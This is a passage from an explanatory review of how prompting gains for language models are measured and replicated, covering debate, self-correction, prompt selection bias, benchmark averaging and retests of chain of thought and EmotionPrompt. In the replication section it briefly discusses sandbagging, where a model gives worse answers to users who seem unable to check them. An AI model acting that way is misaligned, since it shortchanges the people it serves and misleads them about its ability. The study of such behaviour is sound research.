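Choi and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that voting explains most of the gains credited to debate, as *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) notes. They modelled debate as a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value is its current one. In this model, discussion doesn't move the agents towards the right answer on average. *Statistical Scouting* found that debate did only slightly better than voting, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

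Copies of one model may gain little from debating each other, and Hangfan Zhang and colleagues recommended debate between different models in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). Ferreira and colleagues tried this with 80 teams of three models. The debates scored 1.0 points lower than a vote over nine answers from the same three models (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6). They overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% when the agents were copies of one model. So discussion does correct errors, but using the same number of calls to collect independent answers worked at least as well.

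*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) separates the effect of discussion from that of extra rounds. In one version, the agents receive random noise instead of each other's messages, and in another, each agent corrects its own answer alone. According to the subtitle, isolated self-correction "prevails" over unguided debate between copies of a model. However, multi-agent reasoning improves compute efficiency according to the title of a paper by Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, which is cited in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026).

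In a fair comparison, both methods also receive the same information. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier tests of self-correction, including Reflexion's test on HotpotQA, used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. They compared this with using the model's own output to decide, over at most two rounds.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, with the answer key | Revised, without it |
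|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

If the answer key is used so that only wrong answers are revised, revision can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. On a five-option question, a model that is told its first choice was wrong has a 50% chance of finding the right answer with two different random guesses among the other four. Random guessing would therefore have raised GPT-3.5's CommonsenseQA score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with self-correction.

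### When a method is worth its cost

Users may reasonably care less about why a method works than whether it gives more right answers at a price they can afford. A compute-matched comparison is still useful to them, because it shows whether voting would do as well for less money. If adding votes no longer improves accuracy but a more expensive method does, that method provides a gain that more votes would not.

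On the Game of 24, for example, Wang, Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles with the tree search from Tree of Thoughts, but only 17% with a vote over 100 chains of thought. A stronger baseline than the vote is possible, because simple arithmetic can check whether an answer makes 24. At least one of the 100 chains was right on 56% of the puzzles, so they would have solved that many with such a checker. Tree search would have solved 76% with the same checker, which is still clearly better.

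The result was different for GPT-3.5. Tree search solved 25% of the puzzles, while the vote solved 4%. With a perfect checker, however, tree search would have solved 35% and the 100 chains 46%. Wang, Jain and colleagues recommend simpler methods for weaker models, but their figures for this puzzle support that only when a checker is available.

The search's advantage depends on how it chooses among partial solutions. When the program chose at random, the success rate fell from 74% to zero. Grading with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 cut the cost for 100 puzzles from $160 to $34, while the success rate with a perfect checker fell only from 76% to 72%. For code, where voting on whole programs doesn't work, a comparable baseline would generate several programs and choose one using the same tests that the new method is allowed to run.

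Whether two methods use the same computation depends on whether it is measured in calls, tokens or running time. In the test by Ferreira and colleagues, debate and voting used the same number of calls and almost the same number of generated tokens. But debate agents have to read each other's answers, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Wang, Jain and colleagues built a method that produces four answers per call, which beat self-consistency at an equal number of calls but never at an equal number of tokens. A paper can plot each method's score against its total tokens to show whether the highest-scoring method changes with the token budget, and can also report the number of calls and the running time.

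### Choosing the best of many prompts

Suppose researchers try 11 equally good prompts and measure each with an independent standard error of 2 points. The prompt with the highest score was probably lucky. The probability that all 11 errors are below *x* standard errors is Φ(x)¹¹, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below *x*. The mean of the largest error under this distribution is 1.59 standard errors, so the top score will overstate that prompt's true performance by about 1.59 × 2 = 3.2 points on average.

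| Equally good prompts tried | Apparent lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 11 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

A paper that compares the best of several prompts with a single baseline prompt can expect to find a lead even when there is no real difference. This concern applies to EmotionPrompt, which adds an emotional phrase to the prompt, when its score comes from the best of several phrases.

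The inflation is smaller when all the prompts are tested on the same items, for the same reason that pairing makes the estimate of a gap more precise. If the errors have correlation *r*, the lead is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.9, the 3.2 points become 1.0.

Messing describes how Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and only the best score was made public. If the variants were equally good and each received the site's median of 163 votes per model, choosing the best score would add about 45 Elo points, which corresponds to beating an equal opponent about 56% of the time. With 3,464 votes per model, the gain would fall to 10 points. If one language model with one judging prompt replaced the human voters, the gain would still be about 41 points with 3,464 comparisons per model, because the developer could exploit the judge's quirks, which more comparisons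 don't remove.

The simplest remedy, as with temperatures, is to choose the prompt on separate *development items* and then measure only the chosen prompt on the test items. Any real advantage carries over to the test items but luck on the development items doesn't, so selection doesn't inflate the test score. Suppose the 11 prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner will appear about 4.5 points better than average on the development items. On average, half of that lead is real, so the winner should lead by about 2.2 points on the test items. The baseline's prompt needs to be chosen the same way. Researchers who change the prompt after seeing its test score and then test again are using the test items as development items.

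Testing many hypotheses at once remains a problem even with separate items. If there are no real differences, 11 independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43% chance of producing at least one significant result. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.0045, and keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. *Holm's method* gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

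The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* has a different aim, which is to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results below 5%. It compares the *i*-th smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05 × i/m, finds the last one that passes, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. Here is how the three methods would treat a new prompt tested on four benchmarks:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
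|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.0125 (pass) | 0.0125 (pass) | 0.0125 (pass) |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 (fail) | 0.0167 (pass) | 0.0250 (pass) |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 (fail) | 0.0250 (fail) | 0.0375 (pass) |
| 0.200 | 0.0125 (fail) | 0.0500 (fail) | 0.0500 (fail) |

A stricter significance threshold requires a larger test set. With 11 comparisons and a Bonferroni correction, a gap has to be 2.84 standard errors to be significant, so 80% power requires about 73% more items than a single comparison would. The correction also doesn't change the size of the measured gap, so the lead of the best of 11 prompts is still inflated even if it is significant. The number of comparisons should include every prompt that the researchers compared on the test items, whether or not it appears in the paper.

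## What does an average over different benchmarks show?

A paper that tests a method on several benchmarks can average the scores instead of running a separate significance test for each benchmark. This *macro-average* gives every benchmark equal weight, whatever its size. AFlow's macro-average of 80.3, compared with 76.0 for self-consistency, combines F1, pass@1 and shares of problems solved.

### What goes into the average

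An average that weights benchmarks equally gives each item in a small benchmark more weight than each item in a large one. In an average over six benchmarks, one problem from a 30-item AIME year moves the result by 100/(6 × 30) = 0.56 points. One of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems moves it by 0.013 points, so the AIME problem counts about 44 times as much. Equal weighting may suit a reader who cares as much about competition mathematics as about school word problems, but it also gives the noisiest benchmark as much influence as the most precise one.

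The benchmarks also use different units. One needless word, as in "The band Malfunkshun", lowers an answer's F1 from 1 to 0.67. If a method adds such a word to a tenth of its HotpotQA answers, all otherwise perfect, its F1 drops by 3.3 points and its six-benchmark average by 0.6, even though it found just as many answers. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues that most benchmark scores lack natural units, so arithmetic on them tells us little.

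Benchmarks on which scores vary widely also have more influence on how an average ranks the methods. In AFlow's main table, the scores of the eight methods range from 53.4 to 83.4 on MBPP but only from 89.6 to 93.5 on GSM8K. Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that an average rewards improvement most on the tasks where improvement is easiest.

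### The standard error of the average

Suppose methods A and B tie on five benchmarks, and A leads by 6 points on HumanEval. A's average over the six benchmarks is then 1 point higher, and that whole lead comes from about ten programming problems. With scores near 80%, the standard error of the HumanEval gap is 3.1 points by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. This gives a z of 1.92, just short of significance for one run.

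Averaging in the five ties makes the evidence weaker. If the gaps on *k* benchmarks have independent errors, their variances add up just as those of separate items do, which gives

SE of the average gap = (1/k) × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SEₖ²)

A measured tie has an error like any other gap, so the five ties add to the standard error of the average. With 1,319 items for GSM8K, 500 each for MBPP and MATH, and 1,000 each for HotpotQA and DROP, that standard error is 0.76 points and z falls to 1.3. If the five ties had no error, the standard error would be 3.1/6 = 0.52 points and z would still be 1.92.

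The same calculation works for AFlow's table. *FlowMAS* (2026), which tests a later system on the same suite, lists the size of each test set, including 341 problems for MBPP. Seven of the eight MBPP scores in AFlow's table correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 341, so AFlow probably used that set too. The standard errors below apply the rule of thumb to self-consistency's scores, and may be a little too large for the two F1 benchmarks.

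| Benchmark | Test items | AFlow's lead over self-consistency | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 800 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| DROP | 800 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval | 131 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| MBPP | 341 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,055 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| MATH | 494 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Average | | 4.3 | 0.78 |

The average lead is 5.5 standard errors, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain it, though luck could explain the individual leads on DROP, HumanEval and GSM8K. MBPP accounts for 38% of the total lead, and without it the average lead would be 3.2 points. Three quarters of the average's variance comes from HumanEval, MBPP and MATH, so adding more GSM8K problems would hardly make the average more precise.

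How large the lead is depends on the weights.

| Weighting | GSM8K's share of the weight | HumanEval's share | AFlow's average lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark equally | 17% | 17% | 4.3 | 0.78 |
| Each item equally | 29% | 4% | 3.5 | 0.66 |
| By precision (1/SE²) | 53% | 6% | 2.4 | 0.58 |

Weighting by precision gives the smallest standard error. Statisticians often use it to combine several measurements of one quantity, but these six gaps measure different quantities. GSM8K gets more than half the weight largely because its scores are close to 100%, which makes its standard error small but also leaves little room for a gain.

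### Gaps that agree and gaps that cancel

Two later papers on the same six benchmarks show what effect averaging can have. FlowMAS trains a network to assemble a workflow step by step. Like MaAS, the closest competing method, it fits the workflow to the question. Both methods ran five times on GPT-4o-mini. *AgentCo-op* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds workflows from a library of existing tools and instructions, and compares its results with AFlow's published scores.

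| Benchmark | FlowMAS minus MaAS | AgentCo-op minus AFlow |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +2.7 | +3.0 |
| DROP | +1.8 | −3.4 |
| HumanEval | +2.2 | −4.5 |
| MBPP | +2.0 | +3.7 |
| GSM8K | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| MATH | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Average | +1.9 | +0.3 |

None of FlowMAS's six leads is significant by itself under the rule of thumb, and the largest is 1.8 standard errors. But all six are in the same direction, and their average of 1.9 points has a standard error of about 0.74, which gives a z of 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.009. The spread between the five runs alone would give a standard error of 0.15, but that figure applies only to these particular questions.

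The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a bias can affect several benchmarks at once. For example, a parser that misreads one method's answers could lower that method's score on all six. FlowMAS may also have gained from tuning. The FlowMAS team tried several values of two settings on HumanEval with a small Llama model. The chosen values scored 69.6%, the same as in the main results for that model, which suggests that the team compared the settings on the test problems.

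AgentCo-op's average is slightly higher than AFlow's, but AFlow scores 3.4 points higher on DROP. On these figures, AFlow would be the better choice for questions like DROP's. AFlow would also have the higher average if any one of HotpotQA, MBPP or MATH were left out.

*Cochran's Q* tests whether gaps vary more than noise would explain. It measures how many standard errors each gap is from the gaps' precision-weighted average, then adds up the squares. For AgentCo-op and AFlow, the sum is 20, compared with about 5 typically if the true gap were the same on every benchmark. A sum that large would occur by chance about once in 800 times if both papers used the same questions, and about once in 13 times if they used different ones. Even if the variation is real, differences between the two papers' set-ups could explain some of it.

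### Treating the benchmarks as the sample

AFlow's standard error of 0.78 points applies to new questions of the same six kinds. It is harder to tell whether the method would help on other kinds of task, and the sample for that is six benchmarks, however many items they contain.

There are several ways to test a lead over more than one benchmark.

| Approach | What it assumes | AFlow against self-consistency |
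|---|---|---|
| Average gap divided by its standard error | A point is worth the same on every benchmark | z = 5.5 |
| Combined z-scores | The errors are independent | z = 5.3 |
| Sign test on wins | Every win counts the same, whatever its size | p = 0.03 |
| Signed-rank test | The sizes of gaps can be put in order across benchmarks | p = 0.03 |
| t-test on the six gaps | Gaps follow a bell curve across benchmarks | p = 0.02 |
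| Hierarchical model | True gaps follow a bell curve, and measurement noise comes on top | 3.9 points, standard error 1.3 |

The average gap and the combined z-score treat the six benchmarks as fixed, while the other approaches treat them as a random sample of tasks. The combined z-score is the sum of the six z-scores divided by √6, the standard deviation of a sum of six independent z-scores. With weights *w*, it is Σwz/√Σw². A large result means that the methods differ on at least one benchmark, but doesn't show by how much or on how many.

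Applied to benchmarks instead of items, the sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.03, for six wins out of six. Five wins out of six give 0.22, so a method tested on six benchmarks has to win on all of them for a significant result, and no result on five benchmarks can be significant. A method that wins on 80% of benchmarks in general would win on all six only 26% of the time. Detecting its advantage with 80% power would take 20 benchmarks.

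The signed-rank test ranks the gaps by size and compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses. It isn't much more powerful here, because a single loss raises the p-value to at least 0.06, even if it is the smallest of the six gaps. For AgentCo-op against AFlow, the wins' ranks add up to 11 and the losses' ranks to 10, the most even split possible.

The t-test uses the spread of the leads across benchmarks. AFlow's six leads have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so their mean has a standard error of 3.2/√6 = 1.3, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.9 to 7.7 points. With six benchmarks, the test reaches 80% power when the true average lead is about 1.4 times the standard deviation, or 4.7 points here.

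A hierarchical model separates the real differences between benchmarks from the noise in each measurement. A simple version gives a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for AFlow's true lead across benchmarks. At that spread, AFlow would do worse than self-consistency on about one in ten new benchmarks from the same population. Both figures are rough because the spread is estimated from only six gaps.

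Janez Demšar made the best-known case for rank tests in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), arguing partly that scores on different data sets may not be comparable. He recommended the signed-rank test for two methods and the *Friedman test* for three or more, which ranks all the methods on each benchmark and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. A follow-up test then compares individual pairs.

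In AFlow's table, the Friedman test easily rejects the hypothesis that all eight methods are equally good. AFlow has the best possible average rank, 1.0, while self-consistency has 2.8 and chain of thought 4.9. But with eight methods and six benchmarks, the usual follow-up test requires a difference of 4.3 ranks, so it can't separate AFlow from either. A less strict version, which compares only the new method with the others, requires 3.8 ranks and separates AFlow from chain of thought but not from self-consistency. The average gap had a z of 5.5 on the same data. Ranks discard the size of each lead and the number of questions behind it, which is most of the evidence in this table.

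All the approaches that treat benchmarks as a sample also assume that the sample is random, but researchers don't choose benchmarks at random. They may pick tasks that suit their method, or drop a benchmark after a disappointing result. Researchers who reuse the AFlow suite in later papers have less freedom to pick, but they already know which ideas work on those six benchmarks.

The six benchmarks also overlap in the kinds of task they cover. HumanEval and MBPP both require writing short Python functions, and one of AFlow's building blocks runs tests on a program. AFlow's lead over self-consistency averages 6.5 points on these two programming benchmarks, 3.3 on mathematics and 3.2 on question answering. Adding two more programming benchmarks with similar leads would raise its average lead from 4.3 to 4.9 points without any change to the method.

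### Rankings instead of averages

*Rank aggregation* combines the rankings of the methods on each benchmark into one overall ranking. A *Borda count* adds up each method's ranks. *Kemeny's rule* picks the overall ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results on the benchmarks. HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, ranks models by how often each one beats another.

Zhang and Hardt treat benchmarks as voters and models as candidates, which lets them apply Arrow's impossibility theorem from the theory of elections. With at least three candidates and three benchmarks, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of results:

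- No single benchmark always decides the outcome.
- If A beats B on every benchmark, A finishes above B.
- Whether A finishes above B depends only on how those two compare on each benchmark, and not on which other candidates are in the table.

Ranking by wins fails the last condition. In an example from their paper, three candidates compete on nine benchmarks, and then a fourth joins.

| Number of benchmarks | Order with three candidates | Order after D joins |
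|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B each have 10 pairwise wins and C has 7. Adding D raises B to 19, A to 16 and C to 9. (The paper counts 17 for A, an error that doesn't affect the order.) B now ranks ahead of A, although the results of A, B and C are the same as before on every benchmark. In a prompting paper that ranked methods by pairwise wins, the choice of weak baselines could decide which of two strong methods came first. Plain averages don't have this problem, because adding D doesn't change the averages of A and B.

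Averages are sensitive to other changes that arguably shouldn't matter. If someone replaces some of a task's answer key with random labels, every score moves towards chance and the gaps between methods shrink in proportion. The order of the methods on that task should stay the same, but the task now has less influence on the average.

Zhang and Hardt tested seven suites that average scores and eleven that rank models by wins. For each suite they measured *diversity*, how much its tasks disagree about the order of the models, and *sensitivity*, the largest change in the overall ranking that they could produce with random labels or extra weak models. More diverse suites were more sensitive. With sensitivity measured as the share of model pairs that changed order, the correlation was 0.96 for suites that average scores and 0.61 for those that rank by wins. They could reverse 54% of the pairs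 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks disagree a great deal, and 12% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that mostly agree.

The 54% is a worst case, found by an optimiser that searched for the most disruptive mixture of noise and could randomise up to about 99% of a task's labels. When at least half of every task's labels had to stay correct, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. The fitted trend also includes two artificial suites, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which probably make it look stronger than it would with the real suites alone. Even so, there is reason to expect the trade-off, because changing the tasks' weights can alter the overall order only if the tasks produce different orders.

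By the same measure, where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means unrelated ones, the six benchmarks in AFlow's table have a diversity of about 0.23. Their rankings of the eight methods are fairly similar, and AFlow leads on all six, so it comes first under any weights. AgentCo-op and AFlow split the benchmarks four to two, so the weights determine which of them has the higher average. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024) is a Python package that computes diversity and sensitivity for other suites.

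Moritz Hardt has since written a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. His book gives evidence that rankings can be dependable even on a crude test. CIFAR-10 contains only tiny images from ten classes, but popular image-recognition models rank in largely the same order on it as on the much bigger ImageNet, and ImageNet rankings carry over well to many other datasets.

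That is a good argument for trusting the order of models that differ substantially. It is a weaker argument for trusting the order of prompting methods that score a point or two apart on the same model, because a new sample of questions can change which one scores highest, as it did for the 20 prompts that Du and colleagues compared.

### One number or six

An average is useful to someone who must choose one method for a mixture of work. It also makes it harder for authors to advertise only their best benchmark result, and when the gaps favour the same method, it can reveal an advantage that no single benchmark could detect. Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, publishes such an index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and AIME 2025 and MATH-500 are now among the legacy tests.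 Replacing saturated tests keeps such an index informative, but scores from different versions then measure different things.

The case for printing only the separate results is that readers can compute any average from them, weighted to suit their own work, but can't recover them from an average. Most users don't divide their work equally among programming, mathematics and question answering. There is also evidence that methods have uneven strengths. In the 30-run test by Potamitis and colleagues, the interaction between method and benchmark accounted for one of the largest shares of the variance, far larger than the share from differences between whole runs. They standardised the scores on each task before comparing how even the methods were, so that a task with a wide spread wouldn't dominate. Fleet of Agents had the most even record across the six tasks, and depth-first Tree of Thoughts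 the least.

Printing both takes only one extra column, but the weights need to be fixed before the results are known, because AFlow's lead could be 4.3, 3.5 or 2.4 points depending on the weights. Readers can also use the separate scores to check the arithmetic. Shen and colleagues reran AFlow on GPT-4o-mini and print an average of 74.3, but the six scores in that row average 74.6. This discrepancy is as large as AgentCo-op's lead over AFlow's published average.

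## Which reported gains from prompting have held up on retesting?

Chain of thought still helps models with calculation and formal logic. Most other gains that researchers have retested have shrunk or remain too uncertain to judge.

| Method | What it adds | Result of retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, for calculation and logic | Reasoning before the answer | Survived |
| Chain of thought, for other questions | Reasoning before the answer | Shrank to about one point |
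| EmotionPrompt | A phrase such as "This is very important to my career" | Shrank |
| Expert roles | An instruction to act as an expert | Little effect on accuracy |
| Debate and self-correction | Further calls in which the model revises its answers | Shrank when the baseline got as many calls, or the model lost access to the answer key |
| Threats and tips | A threat or an offer of money | No meaningful overall effect |
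| Politeness | "Please" | Unclear, with opposite effects on two models |
| Re-Reading | The question a second time | Unclear, with gains on some models |
| Rephrase and Respond | A request to restate the question first | Unclear |
| Solved examples, for code | Sample inputs and outputs | Unclear |

### Chain of thought on arithmetic

Kojima and colleagues raised an OpenAI model's score on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Even if each prompt had been tested on a separate set of 600 problems, the standard error of the gap would be only 2.3 points. The 61-point gain is about 27 times that, so one run of each prompt was enough to show it.

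Picking the best wording doesn't explain the gain either. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith. Nine encouraged reasoning and scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. The other seven were misleading or irrelevant, such as "Abrakadabra!", and scored between 9.3% and 18.8%. "Let's think step by step" scored highest on the same problems used to measure its gain, so that gain is probably a little inflated. But the nine averaged 67.0%, still 49 points above the direct question.

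Answer extraction explains part of the gain on some other benchmarks. Kojima and colleagues tried two prompts for extracting the final answer, one adapted to the type of answer and one that was simply "The answer is". The table shows how many points chain of thought gained with each.

| Benchmark | Adapted answer prompt | "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | +61.0 | +56.6 |
| GSM8K | +30.3 | +28.0 |
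| Coin Flip (tracking whether a coin is still heads up) | +78.6 | +34.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) | +42.1 | −2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | −4.2 | −8.6 |

On StrategyQA, the direct question scored 12.7% with the adapted prompt, when a coin toss would score about 50%, probably because most of the replies contained no readable yes or no. With "The answer is" as the prompt instead, the direct question scored 54.3% and the whole gain disappeared. Across the eleven benchmarks tested with both prompts, this change reduced the average gain from 23.8 points to 15.6, but the two large arithmetic gains hardly changed.

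Two years later, in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. Sprague and colleagues don't count the 0.7-point difference as a success, because chain of thought uses more computation.

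Published results can be biased, so they also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but were small or absent on questions about common sense, language or reading. One of the common-sense questions asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day (the answer is a waterfall). Writing out steps doesn't help much if answering depends mainly on recalling a fact like this.

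On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain of thought came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply. Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one version, the model translated the problem into a formal plan and then worked through it. In another, an external program worked through the plan. Chain of thought helped the model carry out its plans, but the external program carried them out better. A model with a calculator or a solver may therefore need chain of thought less for problems like these.

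An earlier test on question answering gave more mixed results. In *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues (2024) tried a direct question and nine reasoning prompts on six models, using 198 questions on common sense, science and medicine. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On GPT-4, the direct question scored 0.71 and the reasoning prompts averaged 0.78. On GPT-3.5, both figures were 0.61. On Google's Flan-T5, only one of the nine reasoning prompts beat the direct question.

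Hebenstreit and colleagues conclude that the gains are robust across models and datasets. Their results support this for GPT-4 and Cohere's Command model, but hardly for the six models together. Across all six, the nine reasoning prompts averaged 0.51, compared with 0.49 for the direct question. The results of Sprague and colleagues would lead us to expect small gains on questions like these.

### Five earlier findings, six models and 750 questions

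*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) is the broadest attempt to repeat such results. In June 2024, they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 at temperature 0. Because many benchmark questions contain errors, they hand-picked 150 sound ones from each of five benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, NumGLUE (arithmetic), ScienceQA (school science) and a set of Cognitive Reflection Tests (puzzles with a tempting wrong answer).

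Four of the five findings were about prompts that improve reasoning. The other was *sandbagging*, in which a model gives worse answers to users who seem unable to check them. These are the average results over all models and benchmarks for every finding except Re-Reading:

| Finding | Added text | Average change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | 0% | 0.80 |
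| ExpertPrompting | A role with expertise in the subject | +1% | 0.21 |
| EmotionPrompt | One of ten emotional phrases, chosen at random | +1% | 0.74 |
| Sandbagging | The biography of a highly educated user | −1% | 0.20 |
| Sandbagging | The biography of a poorly educated user | −1% | 0.27 |

Re-Reading, which puts the question in the prompt twice, produced significant gains on both Llama 3 models but on none of the other four. The chi-squared values for the Llama models, 13.1 and 19.4 (both p < 0.001), correspond to gains of roughly 8 or 9 points on 750 questions. Both gains would stay significant after a Bonferroni correction for every combination of model and added text.

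However, the original prompt may have suited the Llama models poorly. The largest gains from chain of thought and from EmotionPrompt were also on Llama models, both on CommonsenseQA. If almost any extra text helps a model, a gain from repeating the question is weak evidence that repetition itself helps.

*Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025), the journal version of this work, adds two older models, Vicuna and BLOOM, and one more method. Vaugrante and colleagues again found no significant difference for nearly all the techniques.

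*Rephrase and Respond* (2023) introduced a method in which the model restates the question before answering it in the same reply, and reported gains on a range of reasoning tasks. Hebenstreit and colleagues tested a similar prompt, which asked for a restatement followed by step-by-step reasoning. It had the highest average over their six models, at 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the direct question. But the lead may be partly luck, because this was the best of nine prompts on 198 questions, and some of it may come from the step-by-step reasoning rather than the restatement.

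### How EmotionPrompt's 115% became 2.58%

The original EmotionPrompt paper reported a relative improvement of 115% on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. That figure came from the best-performing of the 11 emotional phrases tested. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the published results over all 11 phrases, the relative improvement was 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% over all the paper's benchmarks.

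The fair comparison is between 115% and 4.42%, because both are for BIG-Bench. A relative improvement can also look large when the starting score is low. A rise from 2 points to 4.3 is a gain of 115%, the same as a rise from 40 to 86.

The recalculated gain is too small for most tests to detect. On a starting score of 50%, a relative gain of 2.58% is 1.3 points. If two prompts give different results on 10% of the questions, detecting a gap that small with 80% power takes about 4,600 questions. The 1% average gain that Vaugrante and colleagues measured is therefore not evidence against a small benefit, though it does show that the benefit is far below 115%.

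Vaugrante and colleagues tested only whether short answers were right, so EmotionPrompt might still improve other qualities. For *The Good, The Bad, and Why* (2023), 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to open-ended tasks for performance, truthfulness and responsibility. On most tasks, they rated answers higher when the prompt included an emotional phrase.

### What the retest could have missed

With 150 questions and scores near 80%, a gap must be about 9 points to be significant in an unpaired test, or about 6.5 in a paired test by the usual rule of thumb. The results for one model on one benchmark therefore can't rule out gains of several points.

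Vaugrante and colleagues appear to have used the unpaired test, even though they tested every prompt on the same questions. On StrategyQA, chain of thought lowered the larger Llama model's score by 11.33 points, or 17 questions, and they report a chi-squared of 4.47. The standard unpaired test, with its usual correction for small samples, gives this value for a drop from 120 right answers to 103. McNemar's paired test can't give 4.47 for a difference of 17 questions, since the nearest possible values are 4.45 without a correction and 4.49 with one.

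A paired test might have changed some of the conclusions. The same Llama model gained 8.67 points from chain of thought on CommonsenseQA, with an unpaired p-value of 0.14. If the two prompts disagreed as often as the rule of thumb assumes, the paired p-value would be about 0.02. But each method was tested on 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so chance alone would likely produce one or two results that strong. The 11.33-point drop on StrategyQA could also be due to chance for the same reason.

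The averages over all 750 questions are more informative. By the rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points for a single model and should be no larger for an average over six similar models. An average change of zero from chain of thought therefore rules out an average gain of more than about 3 points on this mixture of questions.

Re-Reading is harder to judge because its inventors reported an average gain of only 2.7% on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If that means 2.7 points, an unpaired test on 750 questions would miss a true gain of this size about three times in four. In the retest, Claude 3 Opus gained 2%, which wasn't significant but is close to the original claim.

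The result for chain of thought also depends on the baseline. Sprague and colleagues told the models to answer immediately in their baseline prompt. Vaugrante and colleagues asked only for the final answer to follow a marker, which left the models free to reason first, so their test in effect compared reasoning with longer reasoning. GPT-4o's replies averaged 531 characters with the plain prompt and 931 with "Let's think step by step", and its accuracy hardly changed.

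The two findings are therefore compatible. Working through a calculation helps, but asking for it adds little when the model would do it anyway. Vaugrante and colleagues object that their results also held for GPT-3.5, which often doesn't reason unless asked. The objection is reasonable, but only one of their five benchmarks was mainly arithmetic, and 150 questions could be too few to detect a gain of several points on it. When the ReasonBENCH team tested GPT-4.1 Nano with repaired prompts and parsers, chain of thought still beat asking directly by 8.5 points.

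Some of the earlier papers also measured something other than right answers. ExpertPrompting reported that a judging model preferred its answers 48.5% of the time, on qualities such as helpfulness as well as accuracy. The evidence for sandbagging came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A retest on other questions shows how far these effects extend, but doesn't show that the original measurements were wrong.

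Vaugrante and colleagues criticise the EmotionPrompt paper for using only 45 tasks and the Re-Reading paper for using only 112. These probably aren't numbers of questions, since a "task" in BIG-Bench is a whole set of questions and the 112 appears to be the number of experiments in the Re-Reading paper. Both papers probably had at least as many test questions as the retest. The criticism that the Re-Reading paper called results "significant" without giving p-values doesn't depend on these counts.

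### Politeness, threats and expert roles

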